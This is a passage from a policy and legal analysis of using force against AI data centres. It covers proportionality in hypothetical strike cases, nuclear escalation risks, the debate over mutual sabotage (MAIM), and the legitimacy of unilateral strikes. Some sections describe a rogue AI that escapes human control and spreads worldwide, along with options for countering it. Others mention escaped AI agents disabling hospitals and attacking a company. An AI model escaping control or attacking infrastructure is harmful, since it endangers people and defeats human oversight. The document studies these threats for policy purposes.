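The military advantage may disappear if copies of a system exist all over the world. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an extreme case in which an AI system is outside human control, has spread or is likely to spread worldwide, and threatens a catastrophe. The paper examines only measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with global effect. It leaves out strikes on computing and power infrastructure because Vermeer's initial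 assessment was that they would be difficult to carry out globally.

Vermeer looks at three other measures, and each has serious problems:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground through an electromagnetic pulse. The effect on the AI system is highly uncertain, while the damage to civilian infrastructure could be enormous and other nuclear powers might retaliate.
- A global internet shutdown could slow the system's spread, but it would disrupt essential services and probably leave some connections working.
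- Specialised AI programs could compete with the system for computing power or try to remove it. Vermeer considers them relatively more promising, but they remain speculative and could themselves escape control.

The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has spread worldwide. It recommends that governments coordinate their plans before a crisis, and it gives the most weight to preventing one. The findings are preliminary, and the paper considers only measures that one country could take alone, which excludes options that might work better. Vermeer suggests that if authorities can identify specific targets, a more local step, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would probably be preferable.

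Vermeer does not analyse the law, but the findings are relevant to it. An attack that would probably fail has little expected military advantage, which could not justify cutting off hospitals and water supplies across whole countries. The plea of necessity would not help much either, because a measure that is unlikely to work offers little protection. In Case 3, the first hours are therefore especially important, because the agents are still on a few known machines and the company or State C may be able to shut them down.

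### Choosing the means for Case 4

State B could use three main kinds of means against the two military halls. The law of armed conflict does not require it to try sanctions before each attack on a military objective. The separate test for self-defence covers whether milder measures would make force unnecessary. But if two ways of attacking offer a similar military advantage, State B must use the one expected to harm civilians less.

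| Means | Can State B undo it? | Likely civilian cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical strike | No, and repairs may take months | Deaths among staff, fire damage and possibly loss of emergency calls | A backup may leave little military advantage |
| Cyber operation | Often, but some data may be lost for good | Low if it affects only military systems, but potentially high if it spreads | State B may be unable to confine it or confirm that it worked |
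| Sanctions, chip controls or pressure on suppliers | Usually | Mostly economic, though broad sanctions can also harm health | Probably too slow to affect a battle |

State B has good reason to prefer a cyber operation because it can restore service if it discovers a mistake, whereas it cannot undo the deaths or fire damage a strike might cause. But people can die during a temporary outage, so a cyber operation that disables the whole campus could be worse than a missile that damages only two halls. State B must choose the cyber operation if it can confine the operation to State A's planning software and expects it to work about as well as a strike.

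Suppose no such operation is feasible, the halls are separate buildings, and the emergency-call system runs in another hall with its own power supply. If the ninety staff are spread evenly, eighteen of them are in the two military halls. Even if all eighteen are civilians and the strike would probably kill them, it might be proportionate if it put the software directing a major offensive out of action for several days. State B would have to choose a weapon unlikely to spread fire to the other halls.

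The answer changes in a case where all ten halls form one building, the strike would probably kill all ninety staff, and emergency calls would stop for six days. State B should then expect about 150 civilian deaths, based on the earlier figures and again assuming that all the staff are civilians. If State A's forces could resume planning elsewhere after ten minutes, the strike would almost certainly be disproportionate, even if State B did not count the civilian servers. Even if the callers' deaths did not count either, the deaths of ninety staff would normally be excessive for a ten-minute interruption.

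## Judging escalation and legitimacy

Whether a strike is lawful does not determine whether it will start a disastrous war or win wide approval. Ministers who accept that it would be unlawful for State B to bomb the campus in Case 4 may still ask what would happen if it did, and whether other governments would condone it. To consider the most serious danger, suppose that State A and State B are at peace and both have nuclear weapons.

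### How one strike could become a war

State B wants only to delay the training run, so it fires a few missiles at the campus and stops. The surprise attack hits State A's military halls and cuts off emergency calls, which is how an enemy might begin a general attack, and State A has no way of knowing that State B's aim is limited. State B can say so, but State A has little reason to trust a government that has just bombed it.

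Public statements made before a crisis also affect how a government interprets a strike. On 9 September 2026, Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, discussed the CNAS report alongside two statements by American officials in *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that nothing else would matter if China got ahead in AI. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, had described private Chinese technology companies as legitimate targets for espionage. Hu accepted that a think tank does not make American policy, but concluded that the threats were more than talk. A Chinese official could similarly infer that the United States was planning an attack, even if it was not.

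State A might also have regarded its training run as ordinary business until the strike, because governments have not agreed on when an AI project becomes a reason to use force. If State A started rebuilding, State B would have to decide, again without an agreed threshold, whether a half-finished hall warranted a second strike.

Both sides would feel pressure to act early. State B would want to strike before State A could copy the finished model elsewhere. If State A expected a strike, it would have good reason to train faster, hide its chips or attack first. Any of these would persuade State B that it had even less time.

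A strike may even create the danger the attacker feared. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor pushed Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. State A might likewise rebuild underground and put its armed forces in charge.

Escalation is not inevitable. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in September 2007 and did not admit it for more than a decade. Its silence made it easier for Syria to play down the incident, and Syria did not retaliate. But Syria was much weaker than Israel and had no nuclear weapons. State A would also find it hard to play down an attack that cut off emergency calls for four million people.

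### Retaliation and the reactions to the CNAS report

The dispute over CNAS's report suggests what retaliation might involve. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog, warned of a war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the dispute, notes that the American and Chinese governments were then preparing talks on AI safety.

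Hartung's point about future use is harder for supporters of a strike to answer. Some of them would risk war to prevent certain national defeat, but they cannot be certain what China would do with the system.

Hu's first response, *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), appeared on 4 September. Writing as a private citizen, he proposed that China treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said China should strike selected American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region. It should also hit the American homeland, and he suggested using a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, which he thought China could easily afford. He wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He said he did not want a war and hoped that a firm response would make Americans afraid to start one.

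Hu is retired and does not speak for the Chinese government, so his article is poor evidence of what China would do. It is better evidence of the pressure Chinese leaders would face after a strike the whole country knew about.

Hu's proposal to target American data centres in the Asia-Pacific region would make a war much harder to contain, because those data centres stand in countries that may have had no say in the original strike. Iran's strikes on Amazon in the Gulf likewise hit data centres in third countries. UNIDIR warns that when armed forces rely on data centres in neutral States, their enemies may extend the war to those States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* suggests that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm a rival.

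The intercontinental missile would be even more dangerous because American radar could not distinguish a conventional warhead from a nuclear one. The president might have to choose a response during the missile's flight of about half an hour.

Advanced AI could make both governments more afraid of losing their nuclear weapons. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues in a commentary that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who develops AGI. It discusses a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. If State B believed State A's system could do this, it would fear losing its deterrent if it waited. State A might use its nuclear weapons before it lost them if it saw the strike on its campus as the start of an attempt to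 disarm it.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that an early superintelligence could completely disarm a nuclear power. Governments can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive an attack. State B therefore has good reason to wait, but only if its leaders share this assessment.

### Whether mutual sabotage would keep the peace

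Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals can make this situation more stable by threatening sabotage in advance, as MAIM proposes. They blame the danger of war on the race to superintelligence, and say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A ladder of smaller steps would give frightened governments options to try before using missiles and leave time to negotiate.

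Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* finds that MAIM lacks most of the features that make nuclear deterrence work. A government can usually see nuclear missiles coming, knows who launched them and can expect enough of its own weapons to survive. It may have none of these advantages against a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not have to meet the standards of a strategy based on retaliation.

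| Issue | Doubt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | A State can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack | Fully automated AI research is a recognisable threshold, and vague thresholds can also deter |
| Detection | Developers may hide or disperse their work, and outsiders may misjudge what a system can do | Large data centres are hard to hide today, and inspections could reveal more |
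| Timing | Automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks | Most projections say months to years, and rivals could agree on an earlier threshold |
| Attribution | A State may not know who is attacking it | Fear of sabotage can deter even if the victim would never identify the saboteur |
| Effectiveness | A developer can rebuild or train somewhere else | AI chips are concentrated in a few places, and protecting them takes time and money |
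| Credibility | A State that fears nuclear retaliation may not dare to act | Starting with small steps and escalating gradually shows resolve |

The two sides draw opposite conclusions about credibility and red lines from similar American threats. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure. The generals did not say exactly what would trigger it, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar warning in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project.

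Both arguments could be right. Everyone recognises an attack on a power grid as hostile, so a vague threat may be enough to deter one. Companies regard training a model as normal business, so a vague threat is less likely to stop them. When the threat is vague, a saboteur also can't be sure how the victim will respond.

Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a more basic problem, which is that a State has little reason to give up its project if it would lose about as much by carrying on until a rival destroyed it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting data centres would make racing more expensive, and that threats could push a State towards less alarming methods. They add that a State reveals belligerent intentions if it hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate. That inference is weaker since the 2026 strikes in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, because any sensible operator might now want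 to harden a data centre.

The reply on attribution addresses the concern about deterrence but not the one about escalation. After an act of sabotage, the victim will look for a culprit, and participants in RAND's exercise chose very different responses depending on whom they blamed.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also estimated the probability of each step in the argument. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If both happen, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent.

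The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that the Chinese attacks cause such a delay and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, and refusing to back down does not always mean war. Still, a government that relied on MAIM would accept a considerable risk of the confrontation it wanted to avoid.

A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article treats stealing a rival's model as a form of MAIM, because theft narrows the gap between the two States. In Case 4, State B might fear domination less if it had its own copy of the system. But theft would not help if the main danger was that nobody could control the system, and it would add a second government that could lose control of it.

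The case for MAIM is strongest for espionage and limited cyber sabotage, which a victim can answer without going to war, and weakest for missile strikes. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed State's data centres is hard to believe, and if that State does not believe it, the threatening State must back down or start a war.

### What the strikes between Russia and Ukraine show

The strikes of September and October 2026 are the best evidence of how retaliation in kind works. Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centres a "forced digital detox" (Meduza, *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox'*, 2026). On 27 September, Russia hit one Kyiv data centre twice and injured three people, two of them children (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children*, 2026). Asked about Ukraine's first strike on Yandex, on 8 October,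 President Zelensky said Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centres and still was (Hyatt, *'We always respond in kind'*, 2026).

Russia's strikes therefore did not frighten Ukraine into restraint. Russia had hit telecommunications and hosting companies, and Ukraine responded by hitting different kinds of targets, including supercomputers, a social network and Russia's largest bank. This suggests that a government cannot count on its rival to limit retaliation to a similar building. Russia also did not use nuclear weapons after losing all or part of three of Yandex's six large data centres, which is weak evidence that a nuclear power can tolerate such losses.

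The evidence is weak because the two countries had been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years and data centres were only a few of the targets. Nobody can say how much the strikes on data centres alone added to the violence. The Russian Defence Ministry's list for one night in late September contained two data centres, a missile warehouse, an electrical substation and port facilities (Xinhua's *Russia strikes 2 Kiev data centers, missile depot in overnight attack* (2026)). When Ukraine hit a 63-megawatt centre in the Kaluga region, which the drone maker Fire Point called Yandex's largest, it also announced strikes on a rocket research institute and a plant that makes missile fuel components (Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026)).

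If two powers were at peace, the first missile would start a war. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, and neither side was trying to stop the other from completing a system that might decide the war. The exchange is therefore weak evidence of what State A would do in Case 4.

### Ways to lower the danger

Governments need a quick way to ask each other what is happening. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written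 statement from the talks included this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026).

The incident channel would be most useful in an accident like Case 3. If agents escaped from an American company and disabled Chinese hospitals, Chinese officials could ask at once whether the US government knew about them. American officials could help shut the agents down before Chinese officials decided that the hospitals were being deliberately attacked. In July, by contrast, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward.

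A channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel also helps less in Case 4, where State B already hears State A's assurances but does not believe them. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the leading AI powers will intensify as AGI approaches, so trust is unlikely to grow by itself. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that high-level talks should include AI safety because no country can manage some of the risks alone.

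Inspections could give State B better evidence than assurances. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one supports MAIM, because without verification each government may break an agreement for fear that the other will do so first. In Case 4, inspectors could count the chips and check whether the training run had stopped. But they could not discover whether State A's leaders meant to attack, and State A would worry that the inspectors were also collecting information for a strike. Using inspectors from countries outside the rivalry would reduce that worry.

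Delaney also considers leaving AI projects somewhat open to foreign spies, so that rivals can monitor and sabotage them without using missiles. That might calm a rival government, but criminals or terrorists could use the same weaknesses to steal the model, so inspection is the safer way to be transparent.

State B can also reduce its own reasons to strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of AGI, whatever course it takes, and concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster. The plan includes ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled military capabilities. If State B can protect its nuclear forces and essential services, it has less to lose by waiting. These protections will not reassure anyone who expects superintelligence to overcome every defence.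 But they would still be useful if that fear proved wrong, whereas State B could not undo a strike.

Governments give up very little by showing restraint in public. When a think tank discusses bombing another country's data centres, officials can say that this is not government policy. They can also avoid treating a rival's commercial success as a threat to national survival. A government that runs the kind of exercise CNAS recommends should include people who know the other side well enough to simulate its response, and lawyers who can say when a proposed strike would be unlawful.

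### Who could approve a strike

Unlike legality, which depends on the rules, legitimacy depends on whether other governments and their publics accept an action as rightful. State B's own view that a strike is justified therefore counts for little. Approval from its allies would count for more, but they may share its fears and its interest in winning, so support from States with nothing to gain would be the most valuable.

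Only the Security Council could make a strike in Case 4 lawful. If State A were a permanent member, it would veto a resolution authorizing the strike. If State B were a permanent member, it could veto a resolution condemning its strike, but the veto would not make the strike lawful, and other governments would be unlikely to see it as approval.

The usual alternative is the General Assembly, which can hold an emergency session under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution when a veto prevents the Council from acting. No State has a veto in the Assembly, and in March 2022 it condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5. But it can only recommend action, and the 1950 resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Case 4 involves at most a threat to the peace. The Assembly could still call for inspections or a pause in training, and a large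 majority would make it politically harder for State A to refuse.

Other governments will also want to see the evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites, which helped persuade doubtful governments. In February 2003, it presented the Council with intelligence about Iraqi weapons, much of which proved wrong. Governments that remember 2003 are unlikely to accept a similar claim about AI without checking it.

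State B would find it harder to present such evidence about an AI system. Satellite images can show ten halls and their power lines, but not what the model inside can do or what State A plans to do with it. The best evidence would probably be stolen documents or intercepted messages, which intelligence agencies are reluctant to publish. State B could let technical experts from uninvolved countries examine the material in confidence and publish their conclusions, and it has six months to arrange this. If it refused to show the evidence to anyone outside its government, others could reasonably assume that the evidence was weak.

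### Whether a strike could be unlawful yet justified

Supporters of a strike may reply that the law sometimes gives the wrong answer, especially when a veto prevents the Council from acting. They usually cite Kosovo. By early 1999, Yugoslav and Serbian forces had driven hundreds of thousands of Kosovo Albanians from their homes. Russia and China opposed the use of force, so NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without the Council's authorisation. When Russia asked the Council to condemn the bombing, the Council refused by twelve votes to three. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, led by Richard Goldstone and Carl Tham, concluded in *The Kosovo Report* (2000) that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate".

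The argument has some merit. A State that openly breaks a rule in an extreme case and accepts the consequences may do less damage than one that stretches the rule to cover its conduct. Courts can also treat an unlawful act leniently. In the *Corfu Channel* case, British ships swept Albanian waters for mines without permission. The ICJ found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty but treated that finding as a sufficient remedy.

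But Kosovo differs from Case 4 in important ways. People were already being killed and expelled in Kosovo, and international observers had reported it. The Council had described the situation as a threat to peace and security. State B has only a forecast of harm, and using the earlier illustrative figures, its analysts would put the chance of an attack at 7 percent. State B would also gain from the strike, because bombing the campus would remove a competitor. Yugoslavia had no nuclear weapons, but a strike on State A could start a nuclear war that would kill many times more people than the war in Kosovo did.

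Even in Kosovo, the results were mixed. Yugoslav and Serbian forces expelled far more people after the bombing began, although most refugees returned soon after it ended. Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing itself killed about 500 civilians.

The general objection to calling a use of force "unlawful but justified" is that each government decides for itself when its case is exceptional. Powerful States would use the exception most, because weaker States would risk crushing retaliation. In 2000, the Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention as having no legal basis.

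In its strongest form, State B's argument is that nobody could control the finished system, so the strike would protect everyone, including State A's own people. Other governments could test whether State B believes this by watching its own AI programme. If it believed that such systems would kill everyone, it would stop building one, invite inspectors and offer to keep its own chips idle while State A's were out of action. Those steps would make its motives more credible, but they would not make the strike lawful or reduce the danger of nuclear retaliation.

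### What others would do with the precedent

A government that breaks a rule has little control over who copies it. NATO governments insisted that Kosovo was a special case, but President Putin cited it in March 2014 when Russia annexed Crimea. The comparison was poor, since NATO had not annexed any territory, yet it helped Russia accuse its critics of hypocrisy.

Earlier uses of force also affect how rivals judge a new threat. In his first article, Hu cited American military action against Venezuela as evidence that the United States would use force to protect its economic and technological dominance.

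Before deciding, State B's ministers should write down the rule that would justify their strike and consider who else could use it. Suppose the rule is that a State may bomb an AI project if it reasonably fears that the project will give a rival military dominance. Once State B had destroyed State A's campus, State B would probably have the leading project, and State A or any third country that feared them both could use the same rule to bomb it.

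A narrower rule would be less dangerous. It could require that inspections have failed, that a wide vote in the General Assembly has supported action, and that an independent body has found that the system threatens people in every country. In Case 4, State B meets none of these conditions, and it has six months to seek the inspections and the vote. If the independent finding went against State B, it would learn before bombing anyone that its fears were exaggerated.
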